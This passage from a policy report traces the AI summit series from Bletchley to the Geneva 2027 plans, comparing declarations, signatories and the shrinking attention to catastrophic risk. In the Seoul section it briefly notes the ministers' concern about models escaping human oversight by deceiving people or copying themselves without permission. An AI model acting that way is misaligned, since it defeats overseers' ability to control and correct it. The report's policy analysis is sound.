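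The companies plainly had better access than their critics, but the evidence doesn't show that they used it to choose the summit's subject. Ritchie and colleagues date British worries about catastrophic risk to around 2012 and include Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among those who gave early warnings, so the companies did not invent the subject for the summit. A company that describes its own product as a potential catastrophe also invites scrutiny, and at the summit these companies promised to let governments test their models. But the promise was voluntary, and Sunak said in the week before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate.

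### Seoul adds two subjects

When a parliamentary committee member asked whether the next two summits would also be about safety, Clifford answered, "It will be for the hosts." He added that South Korea and France had accepted on the basis that it was the AI safety summit. But the founders had no way to hold later hosts to that understanding.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on May 21 and 22, 2024. Its name, the AI Seoul Summit, no longer included the word "safety". The summit produced separate texts for companies, leaders and ministers.

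| Text | Who agreed to it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Agreement on testing before release, November 2023 | Nine companies and ten countries | Not part of the meeting |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | One Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Did not sign |
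| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Joined the discussions but did not sign |

The ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration were the same ten that had met the developers on the second day at Bletchley. China was not in that group, so its absence from the leaders' declaration doesn't show that it had changed its position. Its absence from the ministerial statement is stronger evidence of a change, because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration and sent representatives to Seoul. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions China's participation but doesn't explain why it didn't sign.

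In the Seoul Declaration, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and ministers then used the three words as headings. In the full text, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), six of the 13 numbered paragraphs under these headings cover safety, four cover innovation and three cover inclusivity. The innovation paragraphs deal with support for small companies, the use of AI in manufacturing and finance, and energy-efficient chips. The inclusivity paragraphs deal with digital skills, linguistic diversity and a larger role for developing countries in research.

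Safety took up a smaller share of the Seoul ministers' text than it had at Bletchley, but the ministers were more specific about catastrophic risks. They recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Velasco and colleagues treat Seoul as a precedent for adding the opportunities of advanced AI to an agenda without losing its focus, and this evidence supports that description.

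New members can't account for much of the change. Of the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement, 25 had signed at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand were new, while Brazil, China and Ireland had dropped out. A smaller group of rich countries issued the leaders' declaration, which had the same three goals. South Korea, as host, may have had more influence. Its science minister used the closing announcement to promote low-power AI chips, and the country had good reason to do so because it has a large chip industry.

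The broader agenda didn't satisfy the earlier critics either, since adding inclusivity to the text had not changed who held power at the summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, experts and civil-society groups welcomed the research on safety at Seoul but still objected to the influence of narrow corporate interests and wanted mandatory commitments from companies.

### What the companies and governments promised

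The 16 companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with firms from France, Canada, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that they promised to assess a model's risks throughout its life, set limits on acceptable risk, and explain how they would stay within them. Companies that had not yet published a framework for doing this were to publish one before the summit in France. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) quotes the strongest clause, a promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the limits.

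A company that sets its own limit can set it too high. The governments' promise mattered because thresholds agreed among states would have given outsiders a standard to compare the companies' limits with. Donelan described the two tasks as a pair, with companies deciding when not to release a model and countries working out when a risk became severe.

The ministers said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The British announcement presented this as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, but the wording did not commit any government to producing proposals. The Paris summit ended without any agreed thresholds.

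The promises to meet again and to study the problem were better kept. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, credits the summit series with establishing the panel behind the International AI Safety Report. Only an interim version of the report was ready for Seoul, where Clifford had expected the finished one. Britain and the US also set up AI safety institutes.

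National rules came more slowly. The Bletchley signatories agreed to build policies that matched the risks, and the British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that the government had not yet done so.

Some companies kept their promise to publish a framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, did so in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice built on the commitments from the summits. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to verify, because it takes effect only when a company decides that its model has crossed a limit the company chose.

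## The Paris AI Action Summit, 2025

By Clifford's account, France agreed to host an AI safety summit but dropped the word "safety" within six months. When leaders met in Seoul in May 2024, they ended their declaration by looking forward to the "AI Action Summit to be held in France" (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources). The American and British governments both endorsed the declaration. The new title took a while to catch on. In July, a podcast host at the Washington AI Network (2024) introduced Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the event, and in one sentence called it both France's "own AI Safety Summit" and what the French were "calling an AI Action Summit".

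### Why France changed the subject

The French government had different priorities from the British one. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pouget (2024) observed in July that France had already "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control of frontier systems. Much of the reasoning came from a government-appointed commission that Bouverot had helped lead. The commission treated those risks largely as hype and suspected that they served to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI to the companies already ahead, most of them American.

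One piece of evidence for this suspicion was a US executive order requiring American cloud providers to report when foreigners trained powerful models. The commission saw the order as an attempt to slow foreign developers and aid economic espionage, although, as Pouget notes, the United States had also imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies.

France also had a company that might catch up: Mistral, a startup known for open-source models and worth about $2 billion at the time. France had nearly stopped the EU's AI Act from passing while trying to weaken its rules for powerful systems. Pouget thought a message of openness and innovation would appeal widely, because many countries worried most about missing out on AI. But France would have to convince them that it wasn't simply protecting its own companies.

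The commission did take some risks seriously, including concentrated power over AI, disruption at work, and the loss of languages and cultures. These concerns are recognizable in the summit's five themes, which the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists as AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Catastrophic risk had no theme of its own and had to be covered under trust or governance.

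Companies were a minority in at least one part of the preparations. The working group on governance brought together 29 states, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society groups for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. Safety frameworks were one of many items the group surveyed.

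France had set its course by July 2024, before the US election, so the Trump administration can't have been the original cause of the change, though it may have reinforced it.

Bouverot told AFP that France didn't want to talk "only about the risks", since there was a real opportunity as well, The News International reported. She was blunter about catastrophic risks, dismissing them as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", according to Transformer's *Leaked*, an article from the week before the summit. At the opening ceremony, she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", according to Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Anyone who had followed her earlier remarks had good reason to hear this as a judgment on Bletchley, though on its own it could be a complaint about hype in general.

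About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had just published the first full International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence supported by some 30 countries, including France. According to the forecaster Wildeford's summary in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the experts thought future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, but they found evidence of growing dangers, such as AI that helps with hacking or biological attacks. If Bouverot meant catastrophic risks in general, "no evidence" was too strong.

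### In the hall and in the hotels

The guest list had grown about tenfold since Bletchley. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. CSIS argues that the size made agreement much harder but suited a host who wanted investors.

Macron announced more than €109 billion in AI investment in France over the next few years, with 35 sites ready for data centers, and said France was "back in the AI race", as UnHerd (2025) reported. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with €200 billion for Europe, including a private pledge of €150 billion. Wildeford welcomed the French money but said it was unclear how many years the total covered or what it would buy.

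Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported that speakers consistently said AI's opportunities now far outweighed its threats. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

Most discussion of catastrophic risk in Paris that week took place outside the main summit program. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who counts himself part of the AI safety community, wrote for RUSI that participating organizations hastily arranged talks on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, including some on loss of human control.

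Many of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul had written them by the Paris summit, but CSIS found that none presented its framework there. They used the stage to show new products instead. Mistral had made the same promise but had not published a framework, and Wildeford complained that no one seemed to care. Safety may have had as many hours of discussion in Paris as at Bletchley, but it had lost most of the presidents' and ministers' attention.

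### What the signatories agreed

The joint text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six numbered paragraphs. In the first, the signatories tie the summit to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and name three principles: science, policy standards, and solutions "focusing on open AI models". The last is French policy almost word for word. In the second, they praise diversity in the AI ecosystem and say it is urgent to help developing countries build their own capacity. The word "safe" appears there in a list of six adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure".

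The third paragraph is by far the longest. After a list of earlier agreements reached in other bodies, it sets out six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- keeping AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encouraging uses of AI that improve work and labor markets;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
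- coordinating international governance.

Three projects are supposed to deliver on these. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support and connect public and private projects, with help on data, open models, audits, computing power and funding. The initiative was still rather vague. In a note attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025), Italy told its EU partners that it would decide later whether to join because "there are not enough details".

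The other two projects are for study: an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The signatories slightly overstate the novelty of AI and energy as a summit subject, since the ministers in Seoul had already encouraged low-power chips and greener data centers. Nobody promised to use less energy or to protect any job. As Transformer pointed out, the subjects that had gained most from the wider agenda also got few commitments. Nick Moës, who runs the nonprofit The Future Society, was more positive and called the energy observatory an "important step forward" that matched what his organization had recommended.

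The fourth paragraph of the summit statement lists nine matters for "global reflection", with safety first, ahead of sustainable development, innovation, gender equality, intellectual property and others. The signatories also reaffirm plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

The statement's fifth paragraph is the only one about safety, and it is three sentences long. The signatories say that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential" to international cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They then promise to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The word "risk" occurs nowhere else in the statement, which does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

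The Paris statement also omits the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose before the summit, and it sets no new date for them. Of the 27 countries behind the Seoul plan, 21 signed the Paris statement. The statement also leaves out the International AI Safety Report, although the same ministers had asked for it in time for Paris and it was ready by then.

The sixth paragraph mentions upcoming meetings, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, but not another summit in this series, though India was likely to host one. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking that no more summits in the series be held.

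### The leaked draft

Transformer had published a draft dated January 30, twelve days before the summit closed. The final text matches it almost word for word, and the safety paragraph is unchanged. The draft has "XX" where the final text has "over 100" countries, and the final text has three footnotes that the published draft lacks. The footnotes limit the statement to civil uses of AI, name the platform's nine founders, and connect the planned governance dialogues to an older UN process on the information society.

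One sentence elsewhere in the statement did change between drafts. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the version that EU governments had in early February, which says the participants had "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, the task on which the working group of 29 states had spent seven months. The January draft and the final text both omit this sentence and only "take notes" of discussions elsewhere. Negotiators were apparently still arguing over it in the last week.

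The two texts are nearly identical, which is good evidence that the safety paragraph was fixed by the end of January. Its wording did not change after experts publicly denounced the leaked version. The similarity is weaker evidence that France imposed the wording on governments that wanted stronger language, because the European Commission showed drafts to the EU's national delegations on January 14, 21 and 31, and the Council's note on the endorsement records that the final version reflected their feedback. The leaked draft came after two of those three discussions. The drafts from early January would be needed to establish what France refused, and none of the documents discussed here records a government asking for stronger language on catastrophic risk.

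By February, EU governments had little left to decide. On the morning of February 5, the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked each of them to "answer YES or NO" by noon the next day. All of them said yes after a short extension. This resembles Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which voters can only accept or reject the drafter's proposal, but these governments had already commented on the text, and the deadline came from the Council's secretariat, not the French hosts.

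The response to American pressure better shows how much control the hosts had. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had demanded a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text refers to the environment and the UN several times. It doesn't mention existential risk, but neither did the January draft, so that demand required no change if the Americans made it during the summit. If The Times was right, France kept its own wording and gave up the American signature. It also published the statement although not every intended signatory had signed, so it was not strictly a consensus text.

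### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The Prime Minister of Canada's website lists 58 countries as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The list includes China but not the United States or Britain.

The US government did not immediately give a reason, Reuters reported (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill). The nearest thing to an official explanation is Vice President Vance's speech (*Remarks*, 2025), in which he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He made four main points: that American AI would remain the "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. He also argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit the companies already in the market. The French commission had made much the same argument, but it had American incumbents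 in mind.

Washington had not explained its decision not to sign the statement. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, had predicted from the leaked draft that signing would not suit the new administration. These accounts fit Vance's speech and the demands in The Times, but they are still inferences.

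The British government briefly explained why it did not sign. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a spokesman for the prime minister, who said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security". He added, "This isn't about the US." Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, gave the same two reasons in a letter to another peer. She also wrote that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

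Some doubted the government's explanation for not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green thought Britain was aligning itself with Washington and preferred less precaution than the EU. Alignment with Washington is plausible, and Bradley had advised Britain to consider refusing if the Americans did. But a preference for less precaution fits poorly with the government's complaint that the text had too little about security.

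Britain's stated objection overlaps with that of the safety critics, who also wanted more on dangers to national security, while the objections that others attribute to the United States concern the subjects France had added. A serious passage on weapons and loss of control might therefore have persuaded Britain to sign the statement, but it probably would not have persuaded the United States.

Wildeford noticed four more Bletchley signatories missing from the list: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Philippines. Their absence is harder to interpret, since a government can be missing from the list without having refused to sign.

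### Those who thought it a failure

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, said the leaked statement was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", which he thought inexcusable when the heads of AI companies admitted that their technology could end all life. Bradley complained that there was nothing concrete about technical research or governments testing AI systems.

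Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was hopeful before the summit and told AFP that France had been "a wonderful champion of international collaboration". But his institute later urged countries not to sign the summit's declaration, and he said afterward that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley.

Much of this anger depends on the belief that human-level AI will arrive soon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected it by 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, and called the summit a "missed opportunity". On that view, governments had perhaps two or three more summits to prepare, and they had just used one for something else. Someone who expected the same technology in 2060 could share all the critics' fears and still regard Paris as a minor setback.

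Wildeford criticized the statement and was glad that Britain and the United States had refused to sign it, but he supported other parts of the French program. He welcomed the investment because he wanted the United States to have a strong competitor other than China and preferred data centers in France to ones in China or the United Arab Emirates. He also approved of Current AI, a new foundation with an initial $400 million to help poorer countries use the technology.

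### Those who welcomed the change

The most forceful defense of the change was *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025). MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that policymakers had never really believed in extinction from AI but were embarrassed to endorse the idea and afraid to dismiss it. In this account, they adopted the elastic term "AI safety" so that they could work on real dangers while placating the people MacCarthy calls doomers. MacCarthy thought the concern about extinction then distracted everyone from those dangers, and saw Paris as a chance to push it aside for good. MacCarthy regretted that the American and British governments had not signed the summit statement, which would have made the change permanent.

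MacCarthy wants government institutes to keep testing models for dangers he calls real, including amateurs developing chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and new kinds of cyberattack. Since a biological weapon could kill on a catastrophic scale, he disputes only the loss-of-control part of catastrophic risk, as this report uses the term. His argument is weakened because the Paris signatories left out the weapons too. Of the three dangers, their statement included only disinformation, which it called information integrity. Britain's renamed AI Security Institute, which MacCarthy also cites, supports his argument much better, because the government said the institute would work on weapons and cyberattacks.

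Tasioulas and his colleagues at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called the statement "a welcome shift" away from talk of existential threats. They valued its attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and above all work. They argue that the older emphasis can benefit large technology companies, which often call for regulation in the name of safety, because such rules can keep out competitors. They also think that an economy in which AI serves workers needs antitrust enforcement, incentives for the right kinds of AI and strong unions, and that "AI safety" is a poor heading for these policies.

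Wildeford rejects the claim about companies. Responding to Vance's version, he said that big technology firms mostly lobby against regulation. The two positions could both be true, since a company can ask for rules in public and fight particular bills in private, but his point weakens the suggestion that safety is mainly an incumbents' cause.

The Oxford scholars were still disappointed in the summit, because they wanted democratic governments to agree on how to regulate AI and those governments failed to do so. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's speech as "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The people who welcomed the shift away from existential risk therefore disagreed about what should replace it, and those among them who hoped for more work on present harms got little. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that discussion of those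 harms in Paris was also "notably muted".

He advised safety advocates not to try to win their place back at the next summit, in India. He thought a program covering extreme risk, faster AI development and social harms would set the supporters of each against one another and produce weak results on all three. He wanted a separate process for the most advanced models, with its own technical and security experts. He argued that the Trump administration would also be more likely to accept this process, because it would require far less regulation of everything else.

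## The New Delhi summit of 2026 and the plans for Geneva

India organized the fourth summit around seven themes, which it called "Chakras", and catastrophic risk was not one of them. The New Delhi declaration covers the themes in this order: access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, "Secure and Trusted AI", science, access for social empowerment, human capital (mostly skills), and a final theme that is largely about energy efficiency.

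Security comes third in the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published, and takes up about 100 of its roughly 900 words. Only the passage on AI resources is longer, by a few words.

The signatories devote three sentences to security. They first call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", so they value security mainly because it helps adoption. They then grant that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", without saying what might go wrong, and recognize the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The third sentence is about the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

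A generous reading of "potential security aspects" could include biological weapons. An AFP report carried by Dawn came close to this reading when it described the declaration as cautious on dangers from misinformation to devastating new pathogens. But those examples are AFP's and do not appear in the declaration.

The phrase "industry-led" is also a retreat from Seoul, where governments asked companies for specific promises and set a deadline. The New Delhi signatories mention neither those promises nor any earlier summit. They also leave out the International AI Safety Report, although its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented it in New Delhi, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). They did not single out security for weak treatment, however, since the word "voluntary" occurs ten times, at least once under every theme.

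### The four texts side by side

The Seoul row covers the ministers' statement. Counts of "risk" include "risks".

| Text | Signatories | Length | "Risk" | "Safety" | Catastrophic harms named | Dated commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | About 1,200 words | About 18 | About 12 | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or problems of control, with special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | To meet again in 2024 |
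| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 13 numbered paragraphs | Frequent | Frequent | Chemical and biological weapons; systems that escape human oversight | An ambition to propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | About 850 words | 1 | 4 | None | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | About 900 words | 0 | 0 | None | None |

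Lack of room can't explain the zeros in the last row. The text gave each of its seven themes about 100 words, so a 20-word sentence on weapons or loss of control would have fit. Either nobody with influence over the draft wanted such a sentence, or somebody objected to it.

### What the drafts show

European Union papers give a partial history of the text. The Council of the European Union's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), a restricted paper of January 15, records that the European Commission planned to join talks on a declaration. National officials were to discuss the plan a week later. By February 10 they had a full text, labeled "revised" in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Three days later the Council's secretariat circulated the same wording for endorsement, as *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

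The final declaration differs from the February 10 draft only in spelling, grammar and placeholders. The drafters corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity", for example, and filled in the list of countries.

No version earlier than the revised draft appears to be public, nor does any account of what the drafters removed or who asked them to. India's first version may have had a strong passage on catastrophic risk that others struck out, or it may never have mentioned the subject. It is therefore unclear whether the host used its control of the drafting to shape the text or whether the text was softened, as is common, so that everyone could agree.

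The drafts show that the substance was settled at least nine days before the leaders met, so nothing said in New Delhi affected it. They also help explain why India did not publish the declaration on Friday, February 20, as planned. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reports that the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke that day of "huge consensus" but would not give details, and said he hoped to pass 80 signatories. The government said it was waiting a day to collect as many signatures as possible, according to Aletihad (2026). The unchanged text supports that explanation, since a dispute over wording would probably have led to some changes.

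The late signatures also explain most of the differences among press counts. Dawn gave 86 countries. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR, gave 88 countries and organizations on the evening of February 21. The official list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

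### How rivals came to sign the same text

The United States and the European Union could both endorse the New Delhi declaration because it requires nothing of either. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said on the Friday, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States then endorsed the declaration, though it had not endorsed the one in Paris. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the EU's endorsement as part of its commitment to strengthening global AI governance.

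Brookings reads the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right, but the Americans may also have signed because the New Delhi declaration omits or softens several things they had reportedly objected to in Paris. It has nothing on existential risk, the UN or diversity, and it addresses the environment mainly by calling for energy-efficient systems. The signatories also twice promise to respect national sovereignty or national laws. India may not have written any of this with Washington in mind, but a drafter who wanted the American signature would have produced a similar text.

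US officials also used the summit to promote exports of American chips, cloud services and models, according to Brookings. They presented these as a way for other countries to gain control over their own AI. A declaration in favor of "wide-scale adoption" fits the US interest in selling these products. On the same Friday, according to Dawn, the United States signed a separate declaration with India that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

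China's endorsement is harder to interpret. China signed even though Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported that it was "all but absent" from New Delhi, where the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

Britain had explained its refusal in Paris partly by saying that the statement did too little on national security. The New Delhi signatories say even less about it, since "security in AI systems" is a different and narrower subject, but Britain signed. It therefore seems somewhat more likely that Britain was following the United States in Paris. Two summits are not much evidence, though, and Britain had also objected that the Paris text was unclear about global governance, a subject the New Delhi text mostly avoids.

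Even a willing group of governments might have struggled to get more. Leicht told Perrigo that frontier development is heavily concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, so nothing forces the countries that matter most to join a global conversation. On this view, adding signatures does little to reduce catastrophic risk, because most signatories have no frontier developer to restrain.

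### What the companies promised

On February 19, at a separate ceremony for the companies, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments and called company leaders to the stage, including the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Indian developers such as Sarvam also took part. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that the minister promised two commitments but read out four, of which the last two mostly repeat the second.

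The companies agreed to share anonymized, aggregated information about how people use AI, to help governments make better policy on jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen tests of how well AI works in different languages and settings, especially in the Global South. Both promises are voluntary, and the minister gave no deadline for either.

These measures are useful. Usage data could give governments early evidence of which jobs AI is changing, and the unions that criticized Bletchley had wanted governments to look at jobs. Language tests could help with catastrophic risk if they showed that a model answers a dangerous request in Bengali after refusing it in English. But the minister's stated aim was for AI to work effectively across languages, which is about quality of service.

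A company can keep both of its New Delhi promises without ever delaying a product, but keeping the Seoul promise could require it to hold back a model that is too risky. The minister neither cancelled the Seoul commitments nor mentioned them in his announcement. Perrigo likewise found that the written New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate on risk.

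### The host's case and its critics

India had reasons for its agenda besides advertising. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000, whereas the Bletchley meeting had been closed. S. Krishnan, the most senior official in the technology ministry, called the open attendance a deliberate effort to democratize the summit and let more people hear leading thinkers on AI. Brookings also says that much of the world wants to take part in AI and fears being excluded by economic barriers, regulation or systems that don't fit its needs. Better testing in languages that the leading models handle badly is a central concern for the people who speak them.

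The summit's tagline was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing startup, told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used it, and that she liked that it made happiness and flourishing respectable subjects. Vaishnaw said that countries "must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A host can reasonably argue that after three summits in rich countries, it was time to discuss who gets the technology.

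Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises", Dawn reported. She thought its broad support, above all the American signature after the refusal in Paris, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and would not meaningfully protect the public.

Her inference is partly right. The American government had said it would not accept restraints on its industry, so its signature is good evidence that the text contains none, but weaker evidence that the industry shaped the text. The United States also signed the Bletchley Declaration, under a different president, and Kak's institute criticized that summit too, for neglecting present harms.

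Those present harms did not gain the attention that catastrophic risk had lost. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) finds no concrete mechanism in the declaration for dealing with bias, misuse of surveillance or job losses. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists". The declaration does not mention human rights, and its main offer to workers is training.

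DFRLab adds in the summit's defense that the earlier meetings weren't designed to produce binding standards either. But some critics only wanted the governments to name the dangers, as they had at Bletchley, and this defense doesn't apply to their complaint.

Stuart Russell, who had accused the Paris organizers of negligence, was milder this time. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was that there were any at all.

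Company executives gave some of the starkest warnings in New Delhi. Sam Altman of OpenAI said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away and spoke of a possible global totalitarian regime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI could arrive within five years. According to Perrigo, the executives devoted most of their speeches to India's potential and spoke to a hall that was more than half empty, after organizers restricted entry at short notice.

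### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo conference center in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the two priorities the government chose in August 2026: AI "as a driver of prosperity and progress for all" and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the summit as the government's delegate.

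The word "safe" is back, but it applies to the use of AI. Unsafe use would include a biological attack carried out with a chatbot's help, but it would include a model escaping its developers' control during testing only if "use" were interpreted broadly.

The Swiss had started planning long before. In internal papers from 2025, collected in UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the communications and foreign ministries hoped to use the event to display Swiss excellence in AI, act as a bridge between rival powers, protect Geneva's standing as a home for international organizations, promote AI that serves human rights and humanitarian law, and encourage Swiss businesses to use the technology. The officials say that global rules should control risks appropriately. But the harms they name are discrimination, opaque decisions, misuse of personal data and unequal access,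 and they say the safety risks behind the Bletchley summit were in the foreground "damals" (at that time).

According to the same papers, there is no formal procedure for choosing a host, but the previous, current and next hosts form a kind of trio, and the current host has a say in who comes next. Switzerland therefore courted India. It co-chaired a working group for the New Delhi summit and budgeted 130,000 Swiss francs for its bid, including an exhibition stand. In December 2025 it was still waiting for an answer, which it expected only shortly before the summit. A government in that position has a reason not to object to the host's draft, though there is no sign that the Swiss wanted stronger language on risk and kept quiet.

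Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced the Geneva summit while in New Delhi and said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028. If the custom holds, the trio for Geneva will be India, Switzerland and the Emirates.

Money may also influence the Geneva agenda. The Swiss planned to spend about 5 million francs, compared with the roughly 43 million they estimated for Bletchley, and needed about 2 million of it from other budgets or outside partners. A sponsor that pays at least 250,000 francs gets a place on a panel in the official program, VIP access and the chance to hold its own event. A panel seat does not give a sponsor control over drafting, and the promised money came from cantons, companies, foundations and universities. But a bank is more likely than a group that studies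 loss of control to have 250,000 francs for a seat.

Public consultation on the Geneva summit did not make catastrophic risk a higher priority. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarizes a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions from the spring. Contributors were tired of declarations and wanted practical tools. They focused mainly on open, trustworthy infrastructure and on AI's effects on security, humanitarian law and human rights, especially in war. Some asked for safety tests that are compatible across countries, while some at the roundtable wanted less discussion of risk and more of resilience. The organizers concluded that Geneva should not try to become a universal treaty process.

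### Pressure to change course

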